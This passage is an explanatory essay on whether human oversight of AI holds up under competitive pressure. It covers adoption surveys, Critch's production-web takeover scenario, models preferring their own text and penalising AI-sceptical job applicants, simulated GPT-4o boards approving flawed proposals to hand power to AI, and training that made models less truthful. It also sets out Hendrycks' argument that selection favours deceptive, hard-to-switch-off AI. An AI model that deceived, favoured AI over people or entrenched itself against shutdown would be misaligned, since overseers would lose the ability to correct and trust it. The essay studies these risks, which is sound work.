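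Organisations can also plant test cases. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards whether she spotted them. This keeps targets from becoming too rare and measures how often screeners miss them, which ordinary records cannot do because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. If an agency plants 100 wrong decisions and its reviewers catch 20, the true share they catch is probably between about 13% and 29%. The planted cases have to resemble real errors, which is difficult when nobody knows what form those errors will take.

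Time quotas would set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. With five minutes per case and ten reviewers, 9,160 of the 10,000 daily cases would go unchecked, so a quota works only if the agency also hires more people or uses the software for fewer decisions. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside their output targets, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

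Reviewers also need the power to overrule the system, which Australia's aged-care assessors lack. Formal power may not be enough if disagreeing requires a written explanation and agreeing takes one click. Sánchez supports a proposal that doctors record their reasons for accepting AI advice as well as rejecting it, and that "the system recommended it" not count as a reason.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter test for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the team responsible at short notice, without letting the team use AI to answer. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but the same chance would require 90 audits if only 5%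 would fail. No company has tried the scheme, and few auditors have the necessary expertise and don't depend on the companies for work or access.

These designs address Green's first claim better than his second. They could help people catch more wrong results in individual cases, but even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would not have discovered that the care software was predicting the wrong thing. Planted cases would still provide some of the evidence Green wants before an agency relies on human oversight. If an agency's reviewers caught only 20 of 100 planted errors, it would struggle to present human review as its main safeguard.

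## Does competition force organisations to delegate more?

Careful review is expensive. A company with 119 people to check 10,000 cases a day has higher costs than a competitor with ten who approve most cases with little checking, and its customers probably wait longer for an answer. According to the argument from competition, the careful company will lose business until it copies its competitor or closes. An army that waits for a person to approve every target may also lose to one that doesn't. If the argument is right, better designs for human review won't help much, because the organisations that adopt them won't last.

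### Four incentives

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, name four incentives that could lead firms to hand more work and authority to AI.

Competition is the most direct pressure on organisations to delegate decisions to AI systems. Some researchers expect these systems to make better and faster decisions about investments, supplies and prices, so that firms with strict human oversight fall behind. For example, a lender that answers in ten seconds may take customers from one whose staff need two days, even if the slower lender judges borrowers slightly better.

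Scalability matters because a firm needs years to train an expert and can't copy her, but it can run a second copy of a model for just the cost of computing. LinkedIn's lawyers would need more computer time to review another 200,000 documents, whereas a law firm that relied on human readers would need another team.

Governance gaps arise when the law treats workers and software differently. A call centre that replaces 100 employees with a chatbot no longer has to pay social security contributions for them or follow rules on their working hours. European privacy law already restricted automated decisions in January 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues wrote that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum", so their claim was too strong even then. But rules do lag behind. The EU, for example, has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI.

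The last incentive is to invest less in human skills. A hospital that expects software to read most scans in ten years may train fewer radiologists now, and then need the software because it has too few of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who learn a task with an AI agent may never acquire the skills they need to supervise one.

### A game with two firms

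Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each must decide whether to keep human review. Each cell shows firm A's profit, then firm B's (the figures are invented).

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A earns one more by dropping review, whatever B does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if B keeps review, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop review and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

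Liability can reverse the result. Suppose a firm without review expects to pay L in damages and fines. If the other firm keeps review, a firm earns 4 − L by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the other firm drops review, a firm earns 2 − L by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Keeping review is better in both cases when L is greater than 1. For example, if L is 1.5, a firm that drops review earns 2.5 instead of 3 in the first case and 0.5 instead of 1 in the second, so both firms keep it.

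L is an average over all the firms that drop review, including those that never get caught. If only one in 50 has to pay, the payment must exceed 50 for L to exceed 1. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice that its website chatbot had given a customer about a refund, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline had to pay about C$812, and having staff check every chat would cost an airline many times that amount.

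What the firm is liable for also matters. If courts make firms pay for errors, a firm pays less under whichever arrangement makes fewer of them. In the MIT meta-analysis, when an AI outperformed people working alone, people working with the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone. In such cases, liability for errors would give firms a reason to remove the reviewers.

### What the numbers assume

The game assumes that customers don't care about review or can't tell which firm does it, but some do seem to care. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey of small and medium-sized businesses in which 23% said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and 14% said they now get paid to fix AI output. If such customers added more than 1 to the profit of a firm that kept review, both firms would keep it without any threat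 of a lawsuit.

The figures also include only errors that hurt the firm, so they leave out suitable applicants whom the software rejects. But the drop from 3 to 2 when neither firm reviews need not come from errors. The firms may have saved money and then cut their prices to compete, passing the savings to customers. A prisoner's dilemma between firms can be good for everyone else, so the game alone is not evidence that dropping review does harm.

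Finally, the firms choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose every year, that each keeps review until the other drops it, and that each then drops it for good. If a firm values next year's profit at δ times this year's, keeping review is worth 3 / (1 − δ), while dropping it is worth 4 now and 2 in every later year:

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ), which holds when δ ≥ 0.5

Most firms value next year's profit at far more than half of this year's. At δ = 0.9, keeping review is worth 30 and dropping it 22. But each firm has to notice when the other stops reviewing, which can be difficult. The plaintiffs who sued LinkedIn could not find out how many people were checking its software. The threat of dropping review in response is also weaker with 200 firms instead of two, because a firm that does this to punish one competitor also hurts the other 198.

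Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, finds the same structure among individual users. Each user saves time by not verifying AI output, but if everyone does this, the standards they all rely on decline. Hila argues that communication between users and institutional norms can prevent this decline. For example, a professional body that disciplines members for submitting unchecked work changes the incentives for all of them.

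### The production web

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch took the argument from competition to its extreme in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can also run their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, close deals faster than people can. They increasingly trade with one another, forming a network Critch calls the production web, until together they can operate with no input from outside.

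In this scenario, a web of companies replaces nearly all its workers, with generous retirement packages, and sells people cheap goods. The companies' boards still meet, but cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the web too much to stop it. The web eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

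Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with looser rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. His main point is that they all end the same way. If competition drives the process, correcting one AI system or closing one company will not stop it, because another will take its place. He therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safer.

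Later versions add details. In *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks by Critch and Stuart Russell, the companies learn their aims by imitating human business leaders, so they end up with a loose mixture of profit, size, market share and status. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how automation spreads department by department, and how automated managers hire people through gig platforms to move boxes until robots can do it.

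Competition explains why these companies automate, but not why they turn against their owners. A company whose software faithfully served its shareholders could be just as fast, and those shareholders also need water. The story therefore requires a further failure. Either the software has aims its owners did not intend, or systems that each serve their owners well do great damage together, as fishing fleets do when each catches all it can.

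| Link in the story | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Software takes over parts of management | Observed, for example in screening job applicants |
| Companies that automate more do better | Business surveys show a correlation, but not its cause |
| Companies that keep people in charge go under | Not observed as a general pattern |
| Governments relax their rules to keep up | Partly observed: Britain relaxed its rules and the EU postponed some, but California added protections |
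| Automated companies trade without needing anyone else | Conjecture |
| Nobody can tell what the companies aim at, or stop them | Conjecture |

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that boards will remain essential as long as people are at least competitive at some tasks, including monitoring. But it suggests that if software became better than human tax specialists, directors could probably fulfil their duties without having specialists check the software. Company law might then permit the last steps that Critch describes, and the outcome would depend on whether the technology was good enough.

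### Trading without traders

In share trading, speed removed people from many individual decisions. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites a 2015 estimate that automated systems determined between half and two thirds of US share trading. A trader who needed two seconds to approve each order could not compete with programs that respond in a fraction of a millisecond.

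The best-known failure came on 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. One firm's program was selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-speed programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points. Then the futures exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price of the futures stabilised and began to recover. Many individual shares kept swinging wildly for several more minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

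Software triggered the five-second pause under conditions the exchange had set in advance, without a human ordering it. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, except near the close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. People gave up approving individual trades but kept the power to set limits for all of them and to cancel some afterwards.

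A firm that paused alone while others kept trading could lose a lot of money. A trading halt applies to every firm at once, so none falls behind a faster competitor. Exchanges can impose halts because all the firms trade through them. Lenders and recruiters have no such shared system, so a comparable limit would have to come from a law or an industry standard.

Trading halts do not prevent every failure. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, and one firm's mistake would not have triggered a market-wide halt. According to the SEC, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after traders appeared to sell faster as prices approached the level that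 would trigger it.

### How strong is the pressure?

If firms without AI were quickly losing to firms that had it, adoption should be high or rising fast. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that 22% did at the end of July 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the whole series, which rises from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026, a relative increase of 42% in less than a year.

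AI use has grown quickly, but firms seem to have adopted it about as fast as they had planned to. In surveys from December to May, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Later figures for AI use are close to that range.

Large firms have moved faster. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, up from about 30% in February. He also explains that later figures may not be fully comparable because, following a presidential order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October, with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The share was 25.0% at the start of November, so the new name does not seem to have confused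 many respondents.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of 18% for the end of 2025 with a survey of executives, which implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. He thinks the main reason for the difference is that the Census figure counts every firm equally, and most firms are tiny, while the other counts employees. That can explain only part of the gap, because when Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weight firms by employment in a longer version of the Census survey, the share rises from 18% to 32%. The remaining 46 points must have other causes, such as the wording of the questions and who answers them.

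How firms use AI is better evidence of competitive pressure than whether they use it. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to assist with tasks, not to replace or create any. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. About 2% of firms reported AI-related job cuts. Only about one in ten businesses responded to the survey, so these figures may be inaccurate if businesses with a strong interest in AI were more likely to answer.

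Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In their sample, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. A firm without AI is at little disadvantage if its competitors gain nothing from using it. But the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years.

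Some evidence suggests stronger pressure to delegate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms with better commercial performance use AI more broadly, and that using it in more business functions is associated with more job cuts. Successful firms may have more money to spend on AI, so the first finding does not establish that AI made them successful. Counting job cuts also misses people firms never hired. In the PYMNTS survey, 26% had skipped a hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI, and skipping a hire was about four times as common as a layoff.

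Most firms that have not adopted AI say that it does not apply to their operations, according to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026). They mostly don't describe themselves as falling behind. In an August 2026 New York Fed survey, more than a third of non-adopters worried about privacy or security, and a similar share worried about accuracy. Non-adopters could be wrong about what is coming, as many shops were about online retail. But the worries about accuracy suggest that some firms see a commercial risk in adopting AI too early as well as too late.

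The same surveys contain little evidence that firms have stopped investing in human skills. The New York Fed found that retraining was still common and that only 4% of service firms had laid off workers because of AI. Tran describes strong demand for AI courses in the American Midwest. But much of that training teaches people to use AI, and a course on writing prompts won't replace the practice a radiologist gets from reading thousands of scans.

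### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had advertised its use of AI in customer service. In May 2025 its chief executive said it was recruiting people again because the AI approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* reports that Ford is taking back hundreds of engineers after quality problems with the AI systems that replaced them, and that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed job cuts in customer service because its AI systems were "unable to cope". It also cites a finding that 32% of US hiring managers had cut a role mainly because of AI and later hired someone for the same or a similar one.

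A few well-known reversals don't show how common reversals are, because a company whose chatbot works has no reason to announce it. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, predicts that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire for similar work by 2027. But TechSpot reports that only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced their headcount, so there may be fewer cuts to reverse than the headlines suggest.

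These cases count against the simple version of the two-firm game. The companies cut workers, the quality of their work fell, and they decided it was worth paying for people again. Fortune (2026) describes a related Gartner study in which companies with high returns from autonomous operations had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with low returns. Companies that used AI to make their staff more productive gained the most.

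In all three cases, the reason was poor quality that customers or managers could see. A bank notices angry callers, but it is less likely to notice good applicants whom its software rejected, so it faces less market pressure to bring back recruiters. Rehired staff also cannot necessarily overrule the software, and some may only take the calls it handles badly.

### Using AI without giving up authority over it

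A firm can use AI for almost everything and still have a person approve the important decisions. The Census figures count a firm as a user whether its software corrects spelling or dismisses staff. A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme comes closer to separating AI use from delegation. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 18% used agents. The graduates are not typical of small businesses, and even an agent may need a person's approval before it spends money.

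About 74% of US small-business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Employees in such firms can hand decisions to AI one at a time without the owner choosing to give up authority.

Even a monopoly has reason to drop review once it costs more than the errors it prevents. In the earlier example, reviewers corrected 8 errors per 100 cases with the older machine and 0.4 with the newer one. If a five-minute check costs $5, reviewing 100 cases costs $500, which is $62.50 per correction with the older machine and $1,250 with the newer one. If an error costs the firm $200, review is worth paying for with the older machine but not with the newer one. A firm with competitors has less profit to spend on review that loses money.

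The delay caused by human review matters more for some decisions than for others. A two-second check can make a share trade worthless, but a job applicant who has waited a week for an answer will hardly notice another five minutes. The pressure to take decisions away from people should therefore be strong in trading, card payments and defence against cyberattacks, and much weaker in hiring, benefits and court cases, where the main saving is in wages.

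Armies have a strong reason to value speed and face fewer outside limits than companies. No outside body can pause both sides of a war as a stock exchange can halt trading, and attackers seldom face penalties for their mistakes. But in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding and neither side can easily check the other's compliance, but each has its own reason to comply, because a mistaken launch could destroy both countries. Armies have much less self-interest in keeping people in control of a strike on a single vehicle, because a mistake harms the people inside far more than it harms the army.

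## Do AI systems favour other AI systems and the people who trust them?

Competition can push firms to delegate more to AI than their managers would like, and the software's own choices could also spread delegation. If a screening model gives higher scores to applications written by a language model, applicants have a reason to use one. If it gives higher scores to applicants who trust AI, the firm may slowly fill with people less inclined to check the model's decisions. Researchers have tested for both biases, mostly in simulations.

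### How a small advantage adds up

Selection happens when variants differ, some are chosen more often than others, and the chosen ones are copied. The variants chosen or copied more often then become more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out similar conditions for living things, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that they don't depend on genes. In one of his examples, users moved to the Chrome web browser because it worked better, and Microsoft eventually built its own browser on the same technology.

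If p is a variant's share of the total, its share after one round of choosing and copying is:

p' = p × w1 / (p × w1 + (1 − p) × w2)

Here w1 is the rate at which evaluators choose the variant and w2 is the rate at which they choose its rival. Suppose machine-written text makes up 10% of all text and evaluators choose it 1.2 times as often as human text. Its share rises to 11.8% after one round, 41% after 10 and 81% after 20. Each round multiplies the ratio of machine-written to human text by 1.2, so even a modest preference can make machine-written text the majority if it lasts.

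This advantage may not last. An employer who gets 500 equally polished applications may well start to value a plain one. If the advantage disappears after the tenth round, the share stays at 41%. If it reverses, so that evaluators choose human text 1.2 times as often, the share returns to 10% by round 20.

The third condition also needs checking in each case. A shopkeeper whose machine-written advertisement sells well will probably use the same tool again. But job applicants can't be copied as advertisements can, so a preference for certain applicants spreads only if the people hired later choose others like themselves, or if later applicants learn what to write.

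### Advertisements and abstracts

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues adapted a method economists use to detect discrimination, in which employers receive equivalent applications under different names. They collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people, and had language models write rival versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each description to a list of facts, and a model then wrote a new description from the list.

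Other prompts asked a model to recommend one of the two products, pick one of the two papers for a literature review, or choose a film to buy. Each pair went in twice, in both orders, because many models favour whichever item comes first. These are the results for text written by GPT-4:

| | Models chose the machine-written version | Human judges chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
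| Films | 70% | 58% |

Comparing the AI systems' choices with those of human judges, who did not know who had written what, helps to separate bias from quality. If a machine-written abstract is clearer, people should prefer it too, and to some extent the judges did. The gap between the AI systems' preference for machine-written text and the judges' is therefore only 17 points for papers, but it is 53 points for products, where the judges mostly preferred the human version.

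With text from the older GPT-3.5, the gap was 37 points for products and 11 for papers, and it disappeared for films. Laurito and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, since there were only 13 human judges, about six for each type of text. The judges could say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. More judges could easily shrink the gaps for papers and films, but the judges would have to be very unrepresentative to explain the gap for products.

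Swapping the order stops position from favouring either version, but it can make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written version in 90% of the remaining cases. Overall, it picks the machine-written version 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time, which looks like a mild preference. Llama 3.1 picked the first product 73% of the time, so its measured preference may be too low.

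If buyers' assistants and shopping agents share this preference, sellers will have to pay for a good writing model to get equal treatment. Laurito and colleagues call this a "gate tax". They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade mainly with one another because they prefer one another's offers to those written by people.

### Self-preference in CV screening

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text that it, or a similar model, wrote. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) measured it in hiring, using 2,245 real CVs from before language models were in wide use. Each model read a CV without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. It then chose between its own summary and the original, seeing only those two texts. Both described the same person.

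The bias is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own version minus the share in which it picks the human one. A bias of 82%, for example, means the model picks its own summary in 91 of every 100 pairs and the human one in 9. The five larger models had a bias of between 67% and 82% after statistical controls for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. Smaller models had less bias, and the smallest had none in favour of its own text.

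Such controls cannot fully measure how good a summary is, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models tested this way still chose their own summaries even when people thought the human one was better. Many applicants use AI to polish their own summary instead of writing a new one, and the preference for machine-written text persisted in that case too, though it was often weaker.

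When both summaries came from models, the model choosing between them did not always prefer its own. Before any controls, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own by 39 points. Xu and colleagues suspect that models favour their own text because they can recognise it, but GPT-4o's choices fit better with a preference for a style that several models share.

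To estimate the effect on shortlists, the researchers pooled five human-written CVs with the model's versions of the same five and asked the model to choose four. They ran this 30 times for each of 24 occupations. According to their summary, candidates who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

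The wording leaves the size of the effect unclear. If 60% is a ratio, the machine-written CVs took about 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere in the paper, "more likely" refers to a gap in percentage points, which would mean they took about 3.5. Either way, each candidate competed against a copy with the same experience and education. Real applicants also differ in those respects, so style should matter less to the outcome.

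Two remedies reduced the bias in the paired comparisons:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore who wrote the text | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote seems to work better, but some of the improvement may come from random choices. If the two small models chose at random, they would agree half of the time, and their shared choice would win whatever the large model chose. The large model would decide only the other half of the cases, so the bias would fall from 82% to 41% even if no model had become better at judging candidates. An employer who uses this remedy should also check that the panel still picks good candidates.

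### A penalty for sceptics

Applicants can reveal what they think of AI as well as whether they used it. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether this affects their chances. From the same public collection of CVs, they kept 566 that had a suitable introduction and did not mention AI. GPT-4o then rewrote each introduction in four ways while preserving the facts:

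- The AI-trusting version expresses confidence in AI and supports using it more widely.
- The AI-sceptical version shows knowledge of AI but stresses verification and human decisions.
- The neutral version treats AI as a routine tool.
- The generalist version does not mention AI.

Seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI compared versions of the same CV, and all seven favoured the version that expressed trust in AI over the sceptical one. The margin (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) ranged from 42 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 81 for GPT-4o, which chose the trusting version about nine times in ten.

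All seven models also preferred the neutral and generalist versions to the sceptical one. They favoured the trusting version less consistently. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the neutral version to the trusting one by 34 points, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 2. The common pattern is therefore a penalty for scepticism, which the models often justified by calling the other candidate more "efficient" or "strategic".

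An employer might have good reason to prefer someone who is comfortable with new tools, and Mao and colleagues accept that the preference is not always unfair. But GPT-4o showed much the same pattern for chefs and fitness trainers, whose jobs have little to do with AI. The sceptical candidates also described habits an employer should want in anyone who reviews a machine's output, so a screening model with this preference would make it harder to hire the alert overseers the EU's AI Act calls for.

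The penalty mattered much less when the candidates were different people. In a second test, two applicants from the same occupation competed twice, each having the trusting introduction once. The advantage of trust over scepticism fell to between 0.5 and 19 points, with GPT-4o's falling from 81 to 6. In many comparisons, the same person won with either introduction. Differences in qualification thus mattered more than stance. Stance probably works as a tie-breaker between similar candidates.

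The penalty was difficult to remove. Mao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score skills, impact and professionalism separately and to record attitude in a field that did not count towards the score. The trusting version's lead over the generalist fell from 81 points to 14, but its lead over the sceptical version fell only to 54, and the generalist's lead over the sceptical version rose from 13 points to 63. They suggest that this method may leave statements about human oversight out of the score even when those statements are evidence of a useful skill.

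### Simulated boards

In the second half of *LLM Nepotism*, Mao and colleagues examine what might happen if such preferences determined who runs an organisation. They used GPT-4o to simulate boards of directors. Each board consisted of five copies of the model, all given the same instructions about their attitude to AI, and decided by majority vote. GPT-4o also wrote the proposals and, as an adviser, analysed them for the boards.

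About half of the proposals were sound. The others were persuasive, but each contained one fatal flaw that a reader could find in the text, such as a breach of regulations or figures that did not add up. Some proposals would hand executive decisions to AI agents, and the rest concerned ordinary operations.

| Board | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Flawed proposals to delegate to AI | Other flawed proposals |
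|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% | 72% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 95% | 58% |
| Generalist | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55% | 47% |
| AI-sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13% | 17% |

Despite its caution, the sceptical board approved as many sound proposals as the trusting one. The trusting board approved every flawed proposal to give AI more authority. The percentages are consistent with 37 flawed proposals, each shown twice, once labelled as written by AI and once as written by a person. The label made no difference to the trusting board, but the sceptical board was somewhat less likely to approve a proposal labelled as written by AI.

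These boards were made up of AI models. The instructions for the trusting members described human judgement as "often inconsistent, slow, or biased", and those for the sceptical members called human oversight non-negotiable. A model with the first set of instructions could be expected to approve more delegation. More surprisingly, the trusting board also approved 72% of the flawed proposals that had nothing to do with AI, and the neutral board approved 58% of them, although its instructions did not tell it to trust anything. GPT-4o may overlook or excuse flaws by default, and the sceptical instructions may simply have made it check more carefully. Human boards may also decide differently, because their directors disagree with one another, consult lawyers and risk their reputations.

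The study did not connect its two halves by simulating years of hiring, but the update rule gives a rough estimate. If a model chooses between equal numbers of trusting and sceptical candidates, and trusting candidates have the 6-point advantage that GPT-4o showed when the candidates were different people, the trusting share rises from 50% to 53% after one round. If the same model also decided on promotions, the share would reach about 64% after five rounds. With Claude 3 Haiku's 19-point advantage, the highest of the seven, it would reach about 88%. A typical leadership would therefore still include some sceptics, unlike the trusting boards in the simulation, and their number would depend heavily on which model the firm used.

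### Machine-written text in search

Search systems can also help machine-written text spread. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Sunhao Dai and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite the documents in standard test collections without changing their meaning, then searched the originals and rewrites together. Systems that use a neural network to compare the meaning of a query and a document tended to rank the machine-written version higher, a pattern the researchers called source bias. Older systems that match words tended to rank the original higher.

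The same group's *Cocktail* (2024) extended the test to 16 datasets and found that the neural systems that ranked documents best were often the most biased. *Perplexity Trap* (2025), by Haoyu Wang and colleagues, traced much of the bias to predictability. Language models write text that other language models can easily predict, and neural search systems, which are built on similar models, score such text too highly. Wang and colleagues reduced the bias by estimating this effect and subtracting it from the score.

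Word-matching systems may have no real bias towards human or AI writing. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), Huang and colleagues concluded that these systems favour documents whose words are distributed like those in the query, whoever wrote them. A search engine that receives many machine-written queries might therefore rank the same documents differently.

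In *Spiral of Silence* (2024), Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues simulated a feedback loop between language models and search. The models answered questions using search results, and the researchers added those answers to the collection for the next round of searches. Human-written text gradually dropped from the top results.

All of these experiments used research systems and prepared collections. Commercial search engines also rely on links, clicks and spam filters, which could weaken or cancel the bias. If they do rank machine-written pages higher, website owners would notice that those pages get more visitors and produce more of them, much as they once traded links to raise their rankings.

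### Training models to win customers and votes

The models discussed so far chose between texts but did not change themselves. Developers can also change a model by training it on whatever an audience chooses. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in simulated sales, elections and social media.

In the sales task, the model received a real product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini but with different personalities, said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model to reproduce the winning pitch. This meets all three conditions for selection: the pitches differ, customers choose one, and training copies it. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on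 new products, candidates and news stories, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented products | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented products | 0.91% | 1.27% |
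| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but they became less truthful in five of these six rows. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

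The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method. Its election figures combine the votes won by one model with the disinformation produced by the other. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, equal to about one more misleading pitch in every 300.

Such a small increase cannot explain why Llama won 6 more contests in every 100. Most of that gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing, and the extra falsehoods look more like a side effect. Llama's social media posts even became more accurate as they became more popular. Qwen's results are more worrying because its disinformation nearly tripled on the task where it gained the most.

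The audience was simulated, except in one test where people chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which suggests the sales gain carries over to people. El and Zou did not test whether people also reward the false claims. Outside the laboratory, a customer who receives the wrong watch case can return it and leave a bad review.

### Does selection favour selfish AI systems?

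Hendrycks argues that selection could eventually have much larger effects than slightly less honest sales pitches. He says competition leads firms and governments to give AI systems more work and less supervision. They use different systems, keep the ones that perform best and copy their competitors' successes, so all three conditions for selection hold. He then asks which traits would help a system to spread.

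Being useful helps an AI system get adopted and stay in use, and so does appearing useful if the buyer cannot tell the difference. Weak restrictions can also help. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that a system that never breaks the law can do, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. Being hard to switch off helps too. If a firm has two systems and one is built into everything it does, the firm will probably switch off the other, even if the system it keeps has no wish to survive. Michigan kept using MiDAS after its fraud scandal because it needed the system to handle claims.

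Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they spread a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He argues that developers have already given up safety for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue, but they moved to neural networks, which are more capable and harder to understand.

That definition is very broad. Hendrycks writes that a system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, but the same would be true of a combine harvester that replaces farm workers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies the word "selfish" to an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Such a broad definition makes it easy to find selfish traits that spread, but many of them are very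 different from the deception and pursuit of power that make the conclusion alarming.

The argument also holds only if selection favours dangerous traits on balance. Buyers drop software that embarrasses them, and a model known for lying to its owner would sell badly. Selection can therefore favour honesty wherever customers can check for it.

### Breeding or natural selection?

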